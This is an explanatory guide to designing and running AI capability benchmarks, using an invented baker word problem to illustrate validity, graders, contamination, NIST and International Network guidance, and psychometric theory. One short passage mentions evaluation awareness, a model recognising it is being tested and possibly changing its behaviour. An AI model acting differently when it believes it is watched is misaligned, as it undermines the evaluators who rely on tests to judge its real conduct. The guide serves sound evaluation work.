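# Guidelines for Building AI Capability Benchmarks: Recommended Practices and the Evidence for Them

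## What a capability benchmark is and what can go wrong with it

A capability benchmark is a fixed set of tasks and a scoring method for comparing what AI systems can do. The tasks can be exam questions, broken programs to repair, or errands to run on a mock shopping site. AI companies publish benchmark scores when they release a model. Researchers use the scores to tell whether a new training method helped, and regulators have started to rely on them.

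*ECBD* (Liu, Blodgett and colleagues, 2024) traces how benchmarks for language models have grown. GLUE, from 2018, bundled nine tests of English comprehension. SuperGLUE followed soon after, because many models already seemed to beat non-expert humans on GLUE, and BIG-bench later collected more than 200 tasks. Newer benchmarks often test agents, which are AI systems that use tools and take many steps to finish a job. Checking an agent's work, such as a changed program, takes more effort than checking which of four options an older system picked.

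### One question, six parts

Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, describe a benchmark as a task and a metric that together stand in for some phenomenon, with the developers' claim on top. Their example is GSM8K, a widely used set of grade-school word problems. The phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is to give short answers to the problems, and the metric is an exact match with the answer key. A slightly finer cut gives six parts: construct, items, evaluation protocol, grader, summary score and claim. Any of them can go wrong, and one invented question is enough to see how:

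> A baker fills 12 trays with 8 rolls each and sells 71 rolls. How many rolls are left?

The answer is 96 − 71 = 25. Say the question is one of 200 in a made-up arithmetic benchmark.

The construct is the ability that the developers want to measure, here arithmetic, which nobody can observe directly. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) notes that rulers and scales have a definite metric, while "mathematical ability" has none until someone defines it for a given purpose. The developers have to decide, for example, whether arithmetic includes fractions, or working out from a story which operations to use. The baker question requires that last skill as well as the calculation. If the developers never decided whether they wanted to measure it, a wrong answer could come from poor reading or poor multiplication, and the score won't show which.

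An item is one question or task in the benchmark. If the word "each" is missing from the baker item, the baker has only 8 rolls across 12 trays but sells 71. A system that points out this contradiction is marked wrong. In *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025) found so many wrong answer keys in popular benchmarks that the errors hid real failures. After they cleaned up items from fifteen benchmarks, the leading models of early 2025 still made mistakes on elementary-school word problems.

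According to *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025), an item has task validity when a system can solve it if and only if the system has the target ability. Without "each", the baker item lacks task validity because a capable system can't solve it. It would also lack task validity if it offered the choices 25, 4,000, 90,000 and −6, because a system could then pick the sensible one without multiplying.

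The evaluation protocol covers every choice that goes into running the benchmark: prompts, tools, settings, number of attempts and scoring. If testers cap the length of each response, a model that writes out its working might be cut off at "12 × 8 = 96, so" and be marked as failing at arithmetic, even though its arithmetic was correct. The protocol also fixes the scaffold, which is the software around a model that lets it use tools and act in several steps. If the scaffold includes a calculator, the baker question tests reading instead of arithmetic. Elicitation means adjusting prompts, tools and settings so that the model shows the ability in question, for example by asking it to write out its working. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice*, a 2026 guide from nine countries and the European Union, warns that weak elicitation can make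 a model look less able than it is. Tuning too closely to particular test items also distorts the result.

A grader is whatever determines whether an answer is correct, such as an answer key, a program's tests, a person or a language model. The simplest grader compares the response with the key, character by character. If the key is "25", it rejects "25 rolls" and "twenty-five". Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* describes a real grader that penalised "96.12" because it required "96.124991…". A looser grader that looks for "25" anywhere in the response would accept "somewhere between 20 and 25". Both the strict and the loose grader lack what Zhu and colleagues call outcome validity, which means that a grader reports success if and only if the system really solved the task. Well-known benchmarks have also lacked it, including SWE-bench, a set of real software bugs, where wrong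 fixes passed the tests. Separating outcome validity from task validity makes it clear whether to replace the marking rule or the question.

If the baker item also asked for an explanation, a simple answer key would not be enough to grade it. For such items, developers often use an LLM judge, a language model that grades answers, usually against a written list of criteria. One risk is that the judge accepts a fluent explanation of a wrong method.

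The summary score combines all the results into one number, and there are several ways to calculate it. Suppose a model gets the baker question right three times in four, with each attempt independent of the others. It scores 75% on average if it gets one attempt, 98% if it gets three attempts and any success counts, and 42% if all three attempts must succeed. Anthropic suggests counting any success for tools where one good answer is enough, and requiring success every time where customers expect consistency. If a leaderboard doesn't state which rule it uses, readers can't tell how to interpret its scores.

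The claim comes last, for instance "this model can do arithmetic". The numbers in the baker question are small, which limits what anyone can conclude from it. Bean and colleagues make the same point about AIME, a mathematics competition without calculators. Its problems use numbers chosen to keep the calculation easy, so results on it would not predict performance on larger numbers. *Mathematical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that arithmetic errors rose as the numbers grew, in models that are now well out of date, such as GPT-4o. Whether or not current models share the weakness, 200 items like the baker's support a claim only about short word problems with numbers under a hundred.

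None of these faults is visible in the final score. A wrong key or a harsh grader lowers it, guessable options raise it, and the errors can partly cancel, so a plausible 82% is no evidence that the benchmark is sound. Anyone who reads a few dozen responses will notice the truncated working and the rejected "twenty-five". A vague construct is harder to notice because the responses look normal.

### Validity, reliability and reproducibility

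Construct validity is the degree to which a score is evidence about the construct. Liu and colleagues use the definition of validity from educational testing: "the degree to which evidence and theory support the interpretations of test scores" for a proposed use. A benchmark's validity therefore depends on what it is used for. The baker benchmark might be good for choosing a homework helper for nine-year-olds but poor for choosing bookkeeping software.

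A benchmark is reliable if it gives similar results when repeated, as when five runs of the baker benchmark all give scores between 81% and 83%. Some variation is normal. The International Network notes that a model's outputs vary even at temperature zero, a setting that should remove randomness from its choice of words, for reasons such as how the provider batches requests. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) calls reliability necessary but insufficient, since a benchmark can give the same score every time and still cover its construct badly. Some authors instead use "reliability" to describe the AI system itself, as Vendrow and colleagues do when they ask whether models can be trusted on simple questions.

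Reproducibility is the ability of other people to obtain the same result from the same materials and settings. If one laboratory reports 82% on the baker benchmark but leaves out its cap on response length, a second laboratory might get 74%. Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Cards*, checked 50,461 published combinations of model, benchmark and metric. They found that 96.5% lacked at least one basic setting that an outsider would need to rerun the test, and 95.6% lacked the cap on response length. If the first laboratory publishes its cap, the second may well get 82% too, but the reproduced score might still have little to do with arithmetic.

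External validity is the degree to which a result under test conditions holds in real use. A model that answers every baker question correctly may still misread a customer's email that lists the quantities out of order, corrects one of them, and includes an irrelevant complaint about the price of butter.

### The five stages of a benchmark's life

Some faults arise long after the developers finish writing the items. *BetterBench* (Reuel, Hardy and colleagues, 2024) divides a benchmark's life into design, implementation, documentation, maintenance and retirement.

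During design, developers decide what to measure, for whom, and with which tasks and metrics. At this stage, somebody should ask whether arithmetic includes reading a story. During implementation, developers collect and label the items, write the code that runs and scores them, and try out the benchmark. The missing "each" is a mistake made at this stage, and a trial on a few people would probably catch it. This is also a good time to set aside a held-out set, meaning items that testers use only for the final reported score. For example, the team might reserve 50 of the 200 questions and experiment with prompts on the other 150. In the documentation, developers describe the tasks, how to run them, the reasons for their choices, and the limitations they know of.

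Maintenance begins with release. Users report mistakes and developers fix them. Scores from before and after a fix aren't comparable, so the repaired benchmark needs a new version number. Another problem is contamination, the presence of benchmark items or answers in a model's training data. For example, someone might post the baker question and its answer on a forum, and a company might collect that page as training data. Its next model may then output the memorized answer, 25, without calculating anything.

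Developers should retire a benchmark when its task is no longer relevant, when a better benchmark becomes available, or when it is saturated, meaning that the best systems score so high that it no longer separates them. If five models all get between 198 and 200 questions right, their ranking is mostly noise. When they retire a benchmark, developers should archive the data and code, mark it as retired and point users to alternatives. Anthropic recommends turning saturated tests into regression suites, which developers run continuously to check that an agent still handles everything it used to.

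### Who relies on the scores

How much a fault matters depends on what someone wants to use the score for. A company that develops models or agents mostly wants to know what to fix, so it needs items that its system still fails, and it needs results quickly. According to Anthropic, teams with tests in place can upgrade to a new model in days, while teams without them face weeks of testing.

Buyers want to know which system will work in their own business, so external validity comes first for them. A hospital choosing software to summarise patient notes learns almost nothing from the baker question, however well the developers wrote it. Buyers also need scores for rival products under the same conditions. Researchers compare methods whose scores often differ by a point or two, so they need an estimate of the uncertainty. They also need enough detail to repeat the experiment.

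Governments use scores to check compliance with rules and to judge risk. For the latter, they use dangerous-capability evaluations, which test whether a system could help cause serious harm, for example by having it try to break into a simulated company network. Reuel and colleagues interviewed 12 people for *Evaluation Cards*, including policy staff. All the policy staff brought up whether a score came from the developer or an independent party, and all wanted plain conclusions because they have little time for technical detail. Some governments also test models themselves. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has launched a programme that tests models on data they have not seen, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program*.

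Using unseen data does not prevent evaluation awareness, which is a model's recognition that it is being tested. This recognition may change the model's behaviour. The tidy wording of a problem about a baker's trays of rolls, for example, is a fair clue that the question comes from a test. This hardly matters when the benchmark measures arithmetic, but it matters more when a government wants to know how a model would act outside the test.

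A buyer wants to know how a model typically performs under ordinary settings, while a government worried about cyberattacks wants to know the most it can do after careful elicitation. One protocol is unlikely to serve both, so the International Network chooses how strictly to standardise prompts and settings based on the purpose of the evaluation.

### Building a benchmark and running one

Building a benchmark means defining the construct, writing the items and making the grader. Different people often do the job of running a benchmark, which means selecting an existing one, setting the protocol and reporting the result. Published guidelines often cover only one of these two jobs.

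The International Network wrote its guide for outside evaluators who use existing tests, and it does not cover building evaluations or interpreting results. NIST has split its guidance between two drafts. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (NIST, January 2026) introduced the first, AI 800-2, which covers selecting and running benchmarks, then analysing and reporting the results. *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (ANSI, 2026) describes the second, AI 200-2 from August 2026, which is for organisations that want to build their own evaluations. Builders can also use the checklist by Zhu and colleagues or Evidence-Centered Benchmark Design (*ECBD*), for which Liu and colleagues provide a 20-question worksheet where developers describe, justify and support each design choice.

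Because of this split, builders and evaluators can fix different problems. Someone who runs the baker benchmark can't restore the missing "each" without creating a different benchmark, but they can read the items beforehand and choose another benchmark. The builder can recommend a cap on response length but can't make anyone use it. The two jobs overlap in defining the construct. The International Network asks evaluators to define precisely and operationally what they are measuring, state its scope and measure its sub-components separately. Bean and colleagues had earlier given benchmark builders nearly the same list.

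## What evaluators' guidelines recommend from practice

Much of the published advice on benchmarks comes from people who have built or run many of them. They usually give a reason for each recommendation, but rarely offer experimental evidence that following it improves evaluations.

### Early advice for benchmark builders

Dan Hendrycks and Thomas Woodside began drafting the Center for AI Safety's *Devising ML Metrics* in 2022. Hendrycks, who directs the Center, had already helped build two of the best-known benchmarks for language models: MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in dozens of subjects, and MATH, a set of competition problems. The essay is mostly about how to get researchers to use a benchmark. Hendrycks and Woodside think metrics shape the direction of machine learning research, so anyone who wants researchers to work on a neglected problem should give them a way to measure progress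 on it. In their view, a benchmark has to be cheap, easy to run, hard to game and connected to a real problem. They think these qualities multiply, so one serious weakness can ruin an otherwise good benchmark. Researchers also prefer benchmarks that others already use, which makes it hard for a benchmark to recover from a slow start.

A benchmark should make progress easy to see. Hendrycks and Woodside recommend enough items to detect a one-point improvement reliably, which they estimate takes at least a few thousand. That may be too few. With 3,000 items and a score of 80%, the standard error (the typical size of the error due to chance) is about 0.7 points, so a one-point gain could easily be luck. Hendrycks and Woodside also prefer accuracy to technical measures such as cross-entropy loss, which depends on how much probability a model gave to the right answer. Accuracy has an obvious floor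 and ceiling, while few people know what a loss of 1.8 means. Builders should also publish the scores of people and of random guessing, so newcomers can tell whether 40% is good.

The best systems should score low when the benchmark comes out, because researchers who see 90% will assume little is left to do. Hendrycks and Woodside therefore tell builders to remove the parts that current systems already solve. This is a sensible way to attract researchers, but it changes what the score means. If the developers of the baker benchmark removed every question that today's models answer correctly, a score of 20% would reflect performance on the remaining questions and be a poor measure of arithmetic ability in general.

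Other advice is about making benchmarks easier to adopt. Few researchers can handle text, images and robot control at once, so a benchmark that requires all three will have few users. Some company laboratories ban common software packages for security reasons, so builders should check what their code depends on. The paper that introduces the benchmark should include a trivial method and a better one. Including both shows that progress is possible and forces the builders to use their own benchmark before others do.

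Hendrycks and Woodside also want variety in the items. A program could keep changing the number of trays and rolls in the baker question, but all the questions would have the same structure. Word problems that people write by hand differ in many more ways, which makes them harder to game. ImageNet, a benchmark for recognising objects in photographs, had an unusually large number of categories, and according to the essay, people took about a decade to see that this had made gaming harder. Hendrycks and Woodside therefore recommend copying the features of successful benchmarks even when nobody knows why they are there. This is reasonable practical advice, although a builder who follows it will also copy some features that are there by accident.

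Some of this advice conflicts with later guidelines. Hendrycks and Woodside want one average score, because people can't remember a dozen numbers. They want builders to design a benchmark that never needs an update, so that scores stay comparable over the years. They also oppose having people grade the answers, partly because of the cost and partly because they think it suggests that the builders have no clear idea of good performance. Later guidelines ask for separate scores on sub-skills and for human checks on automated grading. Most of the disagreement comes from a difference in purpose. A single stable number is good for getting a research field to compete, but a hospital or ministry making a decision needs to know how performance varies across sub-skills. The advice against updates is harder to defend for either purpose, since errors in the answer key of a benchmark that never changes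 are never corrected.

### NIST's draft

NIST released AI 800-2, its draft on running automated benchmarks, on 30 January 2026. Its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) produced the draft, drawing on its experience testing models with leading US AI companies. The practices are voluntary and meant for technical staff at organisations that develop, deploy or test AI systems. NIST called them preliminary and asked readers which were established and which were only emerging.

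The guidelines recommend nine practices in three stages. In the first stage, evaluators define their objective and choose benchmarks. Smith (2026), in *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices*, reports that evaluators should write down the ability they want to measure and how they will use the results, then note whether each candidate benchmark measures that ability directly or only serves as a proxy. For example, a company that wants to automate its help desk might settle for a test of reading comprehension. The note would later remind everyone that the test did not measure help-desk work directly.

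Evaluators should also ask whether an automated benchmark is the right tool. Smith writes that NIST considers such benchmarks best for structured tasks with checkable answers that stay the same over time. They work less well for matters of opinion, changing conditions or tasks that a person and a system do together. The objective also determines which part of a model's performance matters. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) quotes NIST's observation that high-stakes risk assessments may look at best-case or worst-case behaviour instead of the average.

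The second stage covers the evaluation protocol, code, runs and debugging. NIST says protocols should allow fair comparisons, resemble real use, keep costs under control and, where the objective calls for it, bring out a model's best performance. Spending more on one of these aims leaves less for the others. For example, giving a model five attempts at each item instead of one reduces uncertainty but costs about five times as much. NIST says whether to allow internet access is an especially important choice, because a model may find the answers online.

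Testing agents requires further settings. The Box Commons' *Comment on NIST AI 800-2* (2026), from a small group that works on agent standards, praises the draft for covering the scaffold, rules for when to stop an open-ended task, and limits on time, money and text. Without such limits, one agent could score higher than another just because it had more time.

In the third stage, evaluators analyse and report the results. NIST distinguishes two sources of random variation, which add up. A model may answer the same question differently next time, and a different sample of questions would have given a different score. Repeated runs reduce only the first. Asking a model each of the 200 baker questions a thousand times would still not show how it handles a 201st. NIST therefore asks for confidence intervals or standard errors, and has published a separate document, NIST AI 800-3, on statistical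 models for estimating them. It also notes that the analysis may leave out other factors, such as the format of the prompt.

Reports should give results for individual items as well as totals. NIST lists releasing transcripts, the full records of what a model did, as an emerging practice. The last practice is to qualify claims so that they don't go beyond what the benchmark covers.

As of early December 2026, NIST had not finalized AI 800-2, but it had published drafts on related subjects. The most recent, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), introduces guidance on uplift, or how much an AI system improves what people can do. "SI" stands for super intelligence. NIST is accepting comments on the draft until 22 February 2027.

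### The International Network's guide

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science finished its guide in July 2026. According to the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), the guide was the Network's first best-practice document, and its completion coincided with a meeting in Seoul with companies and civil-society groups. Written for outside evaluators, who often have little money and few staff, the guide covers objectives, selection, protocol, code, runs and debugging, in the same order as the NIST draft.

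Evaluators begin with the reason for the evaluation, because it affects every later choice. A company that screens job applications may mostly want to avoid missing good candidates or interviewing weak ones, and each aim needs its own metric. Once evaluators have defined what they want to measure, they survey the public benchmarks and discard those so easy or so hard that the models score about the same. They read some of the items themselves where they can. They also consider the number and variety of items, whether answers may have leaked, and whether published scores could serve as a check.

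The International Network then gives three principles for designing the protocol, which it took from the NIST draft:

- **Comparability.** Evaluators should always score every model in the same way. Whether they should also give every model the same prompt and settings depends on the question. If they want to know which model copes best with one particular prompt, they must keep it fixed. If they want to know what each model can do, a prompt that happens to confuse one of them tells them little.
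- **External validity.** The test should resemble real use as far as is practical. An evaluation of a customer-service assistant should have the kind of requests, and the style of conversation, that customers would produce.
- **Cost control.** Evaluators should choose numbers of items and attempts that give adequate precision for the money. The Network leaves open whether cheaper, cut-down versions of an evaluation count as good practice.

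These principles can conflict. For example, real customers write long, messy messages, which cost more to run and are harder to score consistently. The Network recommends resolving such conflicts by returning to the purpose of the evaluation, which is reasonable but leaves a lot to the evaluator's judgement.

The Network says evaluators should have a reason for automating their grading. Evaluators who automate tend to measure abilities that a machine can score easily, even if they set out to measure something else. For instance, an evaluator interested in clear explanations might end up counting correct final answers. The Network accepts automated grading but recommends that evaluators compare it with human judgements on a representative sample.

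Evaluators should keep a held-out set for the final score and number each version of the evaluation, so that anyone can trace a result to the exact test that produced it. They should start with small runs to find bugs before running thousands of items. They should also keep the full logs of both the tested model and any LLM judge, and record the model version, the settings and the company that hosted the model. The host matters because different companies can run the same model with different input length limits, or in a compressed form that performs worse. A quick comparison with the developer's published scores can expose such a problem before the main run.

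The guide's glossary also describes preregistration as best practice. Under the Network's definition, evaluators write, review and approve their planned experiments and a draft report before they get access to the model. This makes it harder to pick the most striking result afterwards and present it as the one they had been looking for. Preregistration would fit between choosing a benchmark and running it, but the guide does not include it as a step.

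The Network's guide covers automated tests because new evaluators will probably run those first. It doesn't cover building evaluations, interpreting results, testing safeguards, assessments that need specialist knowledge, studies of how people perform with AI help, or evaluations of how a model tends to behave rather than what it can do. It also excludes agents, although many of its practices apply to them. For agents, the Network refers readers to the NIST draft and the checklist by Zhu and colleagues, among other documents.

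### The recommendations by stage

The table lists the main recommendations in the order an evaluator would need them. Some of the Center for AI Safety's advice applies only to builders.

| Stage | Recommendation | Reason | Who makes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Define and choose | State the purpose and the construct before testing | They determine the metric and limit what the score can support | NIST, International Network |
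| Define and choose | Note whether the benchmark is a direct measure or a proxy | A proxy needs evidence of a link to the real objective | NIST, International Network |
| Define and choose | Pick a difficulty that leaves room for improvement | Very high scores no longer separate systems | Center for AI Safety, International Network |
| Define and choose | Use varied items | Quirks that many items share can distort the score, and models can exploit them | Center for AI Safety, International Network |
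| Define and choose | Provide a baseline, such as human scores | Readers can't otherwise tell whether 10% is good | Center for AI Safety, International Network |
| Implement and run | Make the software simple and well documented | Researchers give up on benchmarks that they can't get to work | Center for AI Safety |
| Implement and run | Score every system by the same rules | Differences in grading can look like differences in ability | International Network |
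| Implement and run | Match test conditions to real use | Results from artificial conditions may not carry over | NIST, International Network |
| Implement and run | Take care over internet access | Models can look up the answers | NIST, International Network |
| Implement and run | Check automated grades against human ones | An automated grader may be biased or measure something else | International Network |
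| Implement and run | Start small and read transcripts | Averages hide bugs, refusals and misread instructions | International Network |
| Implement and run | Record settings and model versions | Nobody can interpret or repeat the result without them | NIST, International Network |
| Analyse and report | Give the uncertainty | Chance alone can produce small differences | NIST, International Network |
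| Analyse and report | Publish results for individual items | Readers can see where a system fails | NIST |
| Analyse and report | Keep claims within the benchmark's scope | A narrow test can't support a broad conclusion | NIST |
| Analyse and report | Give one headline number | People remember it and are more likely to use the benchmark | Center for AI Safety |

### What commenters told NIST

NIST took comments on its draft until 31 March 2026 and said that it did not plan to publish them. The public can therefore read only the comments that commenters posted themselves, which may not be typical. NIST has not published a reply to the comments. It told commenters on its August draft about building evaluations, *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), that it might release their comments.

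The broadest criticism came in the National Fair Housing Alliance's *Comment Letter on NIST Draft Guidance on Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026), which eighteen civil-society groups signed. The Alliance had tried out the draft by having several language models recommend houses to possible buyers and checking for racial bias and steering (guiding buyers towards or away from certain areas because of their race). It concluded that the most important decisions come in the first stage, because an evaluator who never decides to look for discrimination can follow all the later practices and still miss it.

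The signatories want NIST to name two kinds of discrimination in its guidance on objectives. One is disparate treatment, as when a model gives two buyers different recommendations although their requests differ only in the buyer's race. The other is disparate impact, where a practice that looks neutral leaves one group worse off. They also want separate results for each legally protected group. An overall average can hide poor results for a smaller group. If 80% of buyers are white and 20% are Black, a model that makes suitable recommendations to 95% of the white buyers and 70% of the Black buyers still averages 90%. This is a strong argument against relying on the single headline number that Hendrycks and Woodside favour, at least when the score will influence how a company or an agency treats people.

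Two of the letter's points come directly from the housing test. Staff who checked the raw data by hand found invented information and faulty prompt templates that the automated scoring had missed. The National Fair Housing Alliance also saw a risk in depending on an LLM judge, since its provider may withdraw it and break the whole evaluation. The letter includes no counts, so how often the automated scoring failed is unknown. Still, one clear case is enough to justify a manual check, and planning for the judge's replacement takes little effort.

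Other requests in the letter would turn the draft into a different kind of document. The signatories ask for stricter standards in fields such as housing, lending and health care, monitoring after a system goes into use, and advice on what to do when an evaluation uncovers harm. They also ask NIST to put resources into new benchmarks for these fields. NIST could fairly answer that much of this belongs elsewhere, because the draft is mainly about measuring capabilities. It could not give that answer to the request about objectives, because the draft already tells evaluators to begin with what they will use the results for, and a housing agency's purpose includes obeying the law.

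The researchers at Princeton University complained more narrowly that the draft treats reliability as secondary to accuracy. The Box Commons asked how often evaluators should repeat their tests, given that companies keep updating their models. It also asked for advice on cases where a certificate depends on the result, and for reports that people without technical training can use. It says insurers already use evaluation data to price liability cover, and an underwriter may not know how to use a confidence interval. All of these commenters supported the project and wanted NIST to extend it, and none argued that evaluators should skip any of the nine practices.

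### How much weight agreement deserves

The NIST draft and the International Network's guide agree on almost everything they both cover, but they have a common origin. NIST reports that CAISI hosted the Network's members in San Diego in December 2025, and that the preliminary consensus there reflected many of CAISI's own efforts, including the draft. The United States is also one of the Network's ten members. The guide shows that the other members found the American approach acceptable, but it is weak evidence that they would have arrived at the same practices on their own.

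Hendrycks and Woodside also recommend varied items, baselines and room for improvement. Their agreement is slightly stronger evidence because they started earlier and wrote for different readers. But all these people belong to one fairly small research community and have read many of the same papers.

Evaluators' experience is good evidence that a particular thing can go wrong. If they have watched models search for benchmark answers online, no controlled trial is needed to show that this happens or that cutting off internet access stops it. Other recommendations, such as recording the model's version, need hardly any evidence.

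Evaluators have a much harder time learning from experience how large each problem is, or which practice to drop when money is short. The International Network says it does not know what evaluators with few resources should do first. Its guide makes many recommendations but does not estimate how much any of them changes a score.

Evaluators also learn little from mistakes they never discover. They can soon find out that a grader is too strict by reading transcripts. But they may never hear how the winning model performed for the customer a year later, so they could go on confidently recommending a poor test. NIST's open research questions include how well evaluations before release predict how a system works afterwards, and which design practices make those evaluations more informative. Both guidelines agree on external validity as a principle, but evaluators still don't know how best to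 achieve it.

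## When a score supports a claim about a capability

Psychologists, like AI evaluators, can't directly observe the constructs they test for, such as anxiety and intelligence. In the 1950s psychologists worked out what can serve as evidence instead, and researchers who study benchmarks now borrow heavily from that work.

### The origin of construct validity

In the early 1950s, a committee of the American Psychological Association tried to decide what publishers should investigate before releasing a test. Two of its members explained its main new idea, construct validity, in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955). Checking a test is fairly simple when there is an outcome to compare it with. For example, an employer who gives applicants a block puzzle cares only whether the score predicts good work. Checking is also fairly simple when the test is a sample of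 the job, as a typing test is for a typist. Construct validity is for the remaining cases, where no outcome and no set of tasks fully captures what people mean by a word such as "anxiety".

"Construct Validity in Psychological Tests" gives the example of an imaginary test X, whose scores correlate 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they hear that they have failed an exam. (A correlation of 1 means that two measures rise and fall together perfectly, and 0 means that they have no linear relationship.) That number is enough for someone who only wants to predict sweaty palms. It doesn't show that the test measures anxiety, because ambitious students might sweat too. In the example, scores on test X also correlate 0.45 with other students' ratings of tenseness and 0.68 with an existing anxiety scale, but hardly at all with social class or career plans. If the test measured ambition,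 its scores should have correlated with social class and career plans. Together, these results support the claim that the test measures anxiety, although none of them would do so alone.

Cronbach and Meehl thought a construct gets its meaning from its place in a nomological network, the set of relationships that a theory predicts. If one researcher counts only open assaults as aggression and another includes repressed anger, the same evidence can convince the first that a test doesn't measure aggression and the second that it does. Two laboratories that mean different things by "reasoning" will have the same problem with a reasoning benchmark.

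They also advised researchers to estimate how much of the variation in scores comes from the construct, rather than simply declare a test valid. Suppose a creativity test correlates 0.40 with a test of arithmetic knowledge, and creativity is defined as unrelated to knowledge. Squaring 0.40 gives 16%, so at least 16% of the reliable variation has nothing to do with creativity. If the test also correlates 0.60 with a laboratory task that partly captures creativity, then tentatively at least 36% of the variation comes from creativity. This puts the share between 36% and 84%, a wide range but more informative than calling the test valid.

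Later theorists stopped treating the different checks as separate kinds of validity. *Meaning and Values in Test Validation* (Messick, 1988) combined evidence about content, outcomes and consequences into a single concept. *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (Messick, 1995) described two ways in which a score can fail to support its interpretation. The test can be so narrow that it leaves out part of the construct, or so broad that other abilities affect the score. The baker benchmark has both faults if its developers meant to measure arithmetic in general, since it leaves out fractions and requires reading. Which abilities count as irrelevant depends on the construct. Skill in explaining mathematics is irrelevant to a test of mathematical knowledge, but it is part of what American mathematics teachers call "mathematical power".

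### Four kinds of evidence

Content validity means that the items are a fair sample of what the construct covers. Freiesleben (2026), in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, uses continuing a sequence as an example. One item might be 1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8, 13, and another might be Monday, Wednesday, Friday. A benchmark with only number sequences, even a thousand of them, would have poor content validity, and adding another thousand wouldn't help. Developers can mostly judge content validity before they test any model, by defining the range of possible items and sampling from it.

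Predictive validity means that scores forecast a later outcome. A company that wants to use reasoning scores to choose a model for filling in tax forms needs evidence that models with higher scores make fewer mistakes on those forms. It could run the benchmark on twenty models, have each fill in the same few hundred forms a month later, and correlate the two sets of results. Psychologists call it concurrent validity when the outcome is available at the same time as the score.

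*Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix* (Campbell and Fiske, 1959) introduced the other two. Convergent validity means that different ways of measuring the same construct agree. If the baker benchmark measures arithmetic, it should rank models in much the same order as another team's multiple-choice test about shop receipts. Agreement between similar methods is weak evidence of validity. Two halves of the baker benchmark would also agree, but this would only show that the benchmark is reliable.

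Discriminant validity means that scores don't agree too closely with tests of something else. If the baker benchmark ranked models exactly as a reading test did, its developers would have little reason to call it an arithmetic benchmark. Campbell and Fiske describe a well-known failure from 1936, a test of social intelligence. Three of its parts correlated only 0.23 to 0.31 with one another. But the part on sense of humour correlated 0.48 with the comprehension part of an ordinary mental test, and the part on recognising mental states correlated 0.47 with that test's vocabulary part. The data gave no reason to think that social intelligence was a separate ability.

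Campbell and Fiske also pointed out that every test combines a trait with a method of measuring it, and that the method can affect scores more than the trait does. In a study from 1934, schoolchildren rated their classmates. Ratings of courtesy and honesty correlated 0.74, while ratings of courtesy correlated only 0.13 with a word-association test of courtesy. To separate the two, Campbell and Fiske proposed measuring several traits with several methods each and comparing all the correlations. Measures of one trait by different methods should agree more than measures of different traits by one method.

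### From a score to a claim

Suppose a model scores 82% on the baker benchmark and its developer claims that the model can keep a shop's accounts. Getting from the score to that claim takes several inferences, and each depends on something different.

| Inference | What has to be true | How it could fail for the baker benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| From marked answers to solved items | The items and the grader work properly | The grader rejects "25 rolls" |
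| From these items to similar items | The items are a fair and large enough sample, and the model did not see them in training | All the numbers are under a hundred, or the answers are on a forum |
| From the task to the capability | The task covers the construct, and little else affects the score | Models fail because the stories confuse them |
| From the capability to the job | Models with more of the capability do the job better | The accounts depend mostly on reading smudged receipts |

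Developers can choose how much to claim from a score. A developer who writes "this model solves about 82% of short word problems with small numbers" needs working items and a fair sample, but not a theory of arithmetic. When the evidence is weak, making a smaller claim takes much less work than building a better benchmark.

The inference from performance on a task to a capability is the hardest to support. Freiesleben wants developers to write down the nomological network before they write any items. For reasoning, they could start from a leading theory of human abilities, which places tasks such as continuing sequences and solving logic puzzles under reasoning. The theory also predicts that good reasoners tend to have good working memory, and that reasoning and emotional intelligence are roughly unrelated. The developers would then build a benchmark for each task, combine the scores with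 suitable weights, and check whether models show the predicted correlations.

Theories of human abilities may well not fit language models. Some studies suggest that these models reason very well but have poor working memory, whereas in people the two abilities tend to go together. Either the benchmarks are bad or the theory doesn't apply to language models. Freiesleben would usually suspect the benchmarks first, because machine learning researchers have only recently begun to validate them. That is sensible for a hastily built benchmark, but there is also an obvious reason to doubt the theory, since it is drawn from human test results and models learn in a very different way. Freiesleben accepts that the theory may need revision, but defends it as a starting point because people who read that a model "reasons" will understand the word as they would for a person.

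Some philosophers of measurement hold the stricter view that a test measures an ability only if the ability exists and causes the scores. The psychologist Denny Borsboom defends this causal account. Freiesleben finds it too demanding for language models. Researchers have traced the internal mechanisms behind narrow skills such as addition, but not behind anything as broad as reasoning.

### Chance and human performance

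The simplest baseline for a score is random guessing. On questions with four options, random guesses earn 25% on average. A common correction subtracts the chance score and rescales the rest:

(score − chance) ÷ (100% − chance)

Random guessing on four-option multiple-choice questions scores 25% on average, so a score of 40% is 15 ÷ 75, or 20%, of the way from guessing to a perfect score. Luck also matters in a short test. With 200 such questions, about one in twenty random guessers would score above 30%.

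A system without the ability being tested can sometimes score higher than random guessing would. Civil Comments is a set of online comments that models label as toxic or not, and the correct label is "False" for 89.2% of them. A program that always answered "False" would score 89.2%, while coin flips would score 50%. Developers should therefore report the best score that any trivial strategy achieves, including always giving the most common answer.

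Human scores are harder to collect well. Bean and colleagues found a comparison with people in only 32.4% of the benchmark articles they reviewed. The result of such a comparison depends heavily on who took the test. Nine-year-olds, adults in general and accountants would get different scores on the baker benchmark. "Human level" could refer to any of these groups' scores, the score of the best person in a group, or the score from taking the majority answer of five people. The developers should pick the group that matches their claim and test enough of its members. If ten people average 90% and their scores typically differ from that average by 8 points, the average for the whole group they came from could plausibly be up to about six points higher or lower.

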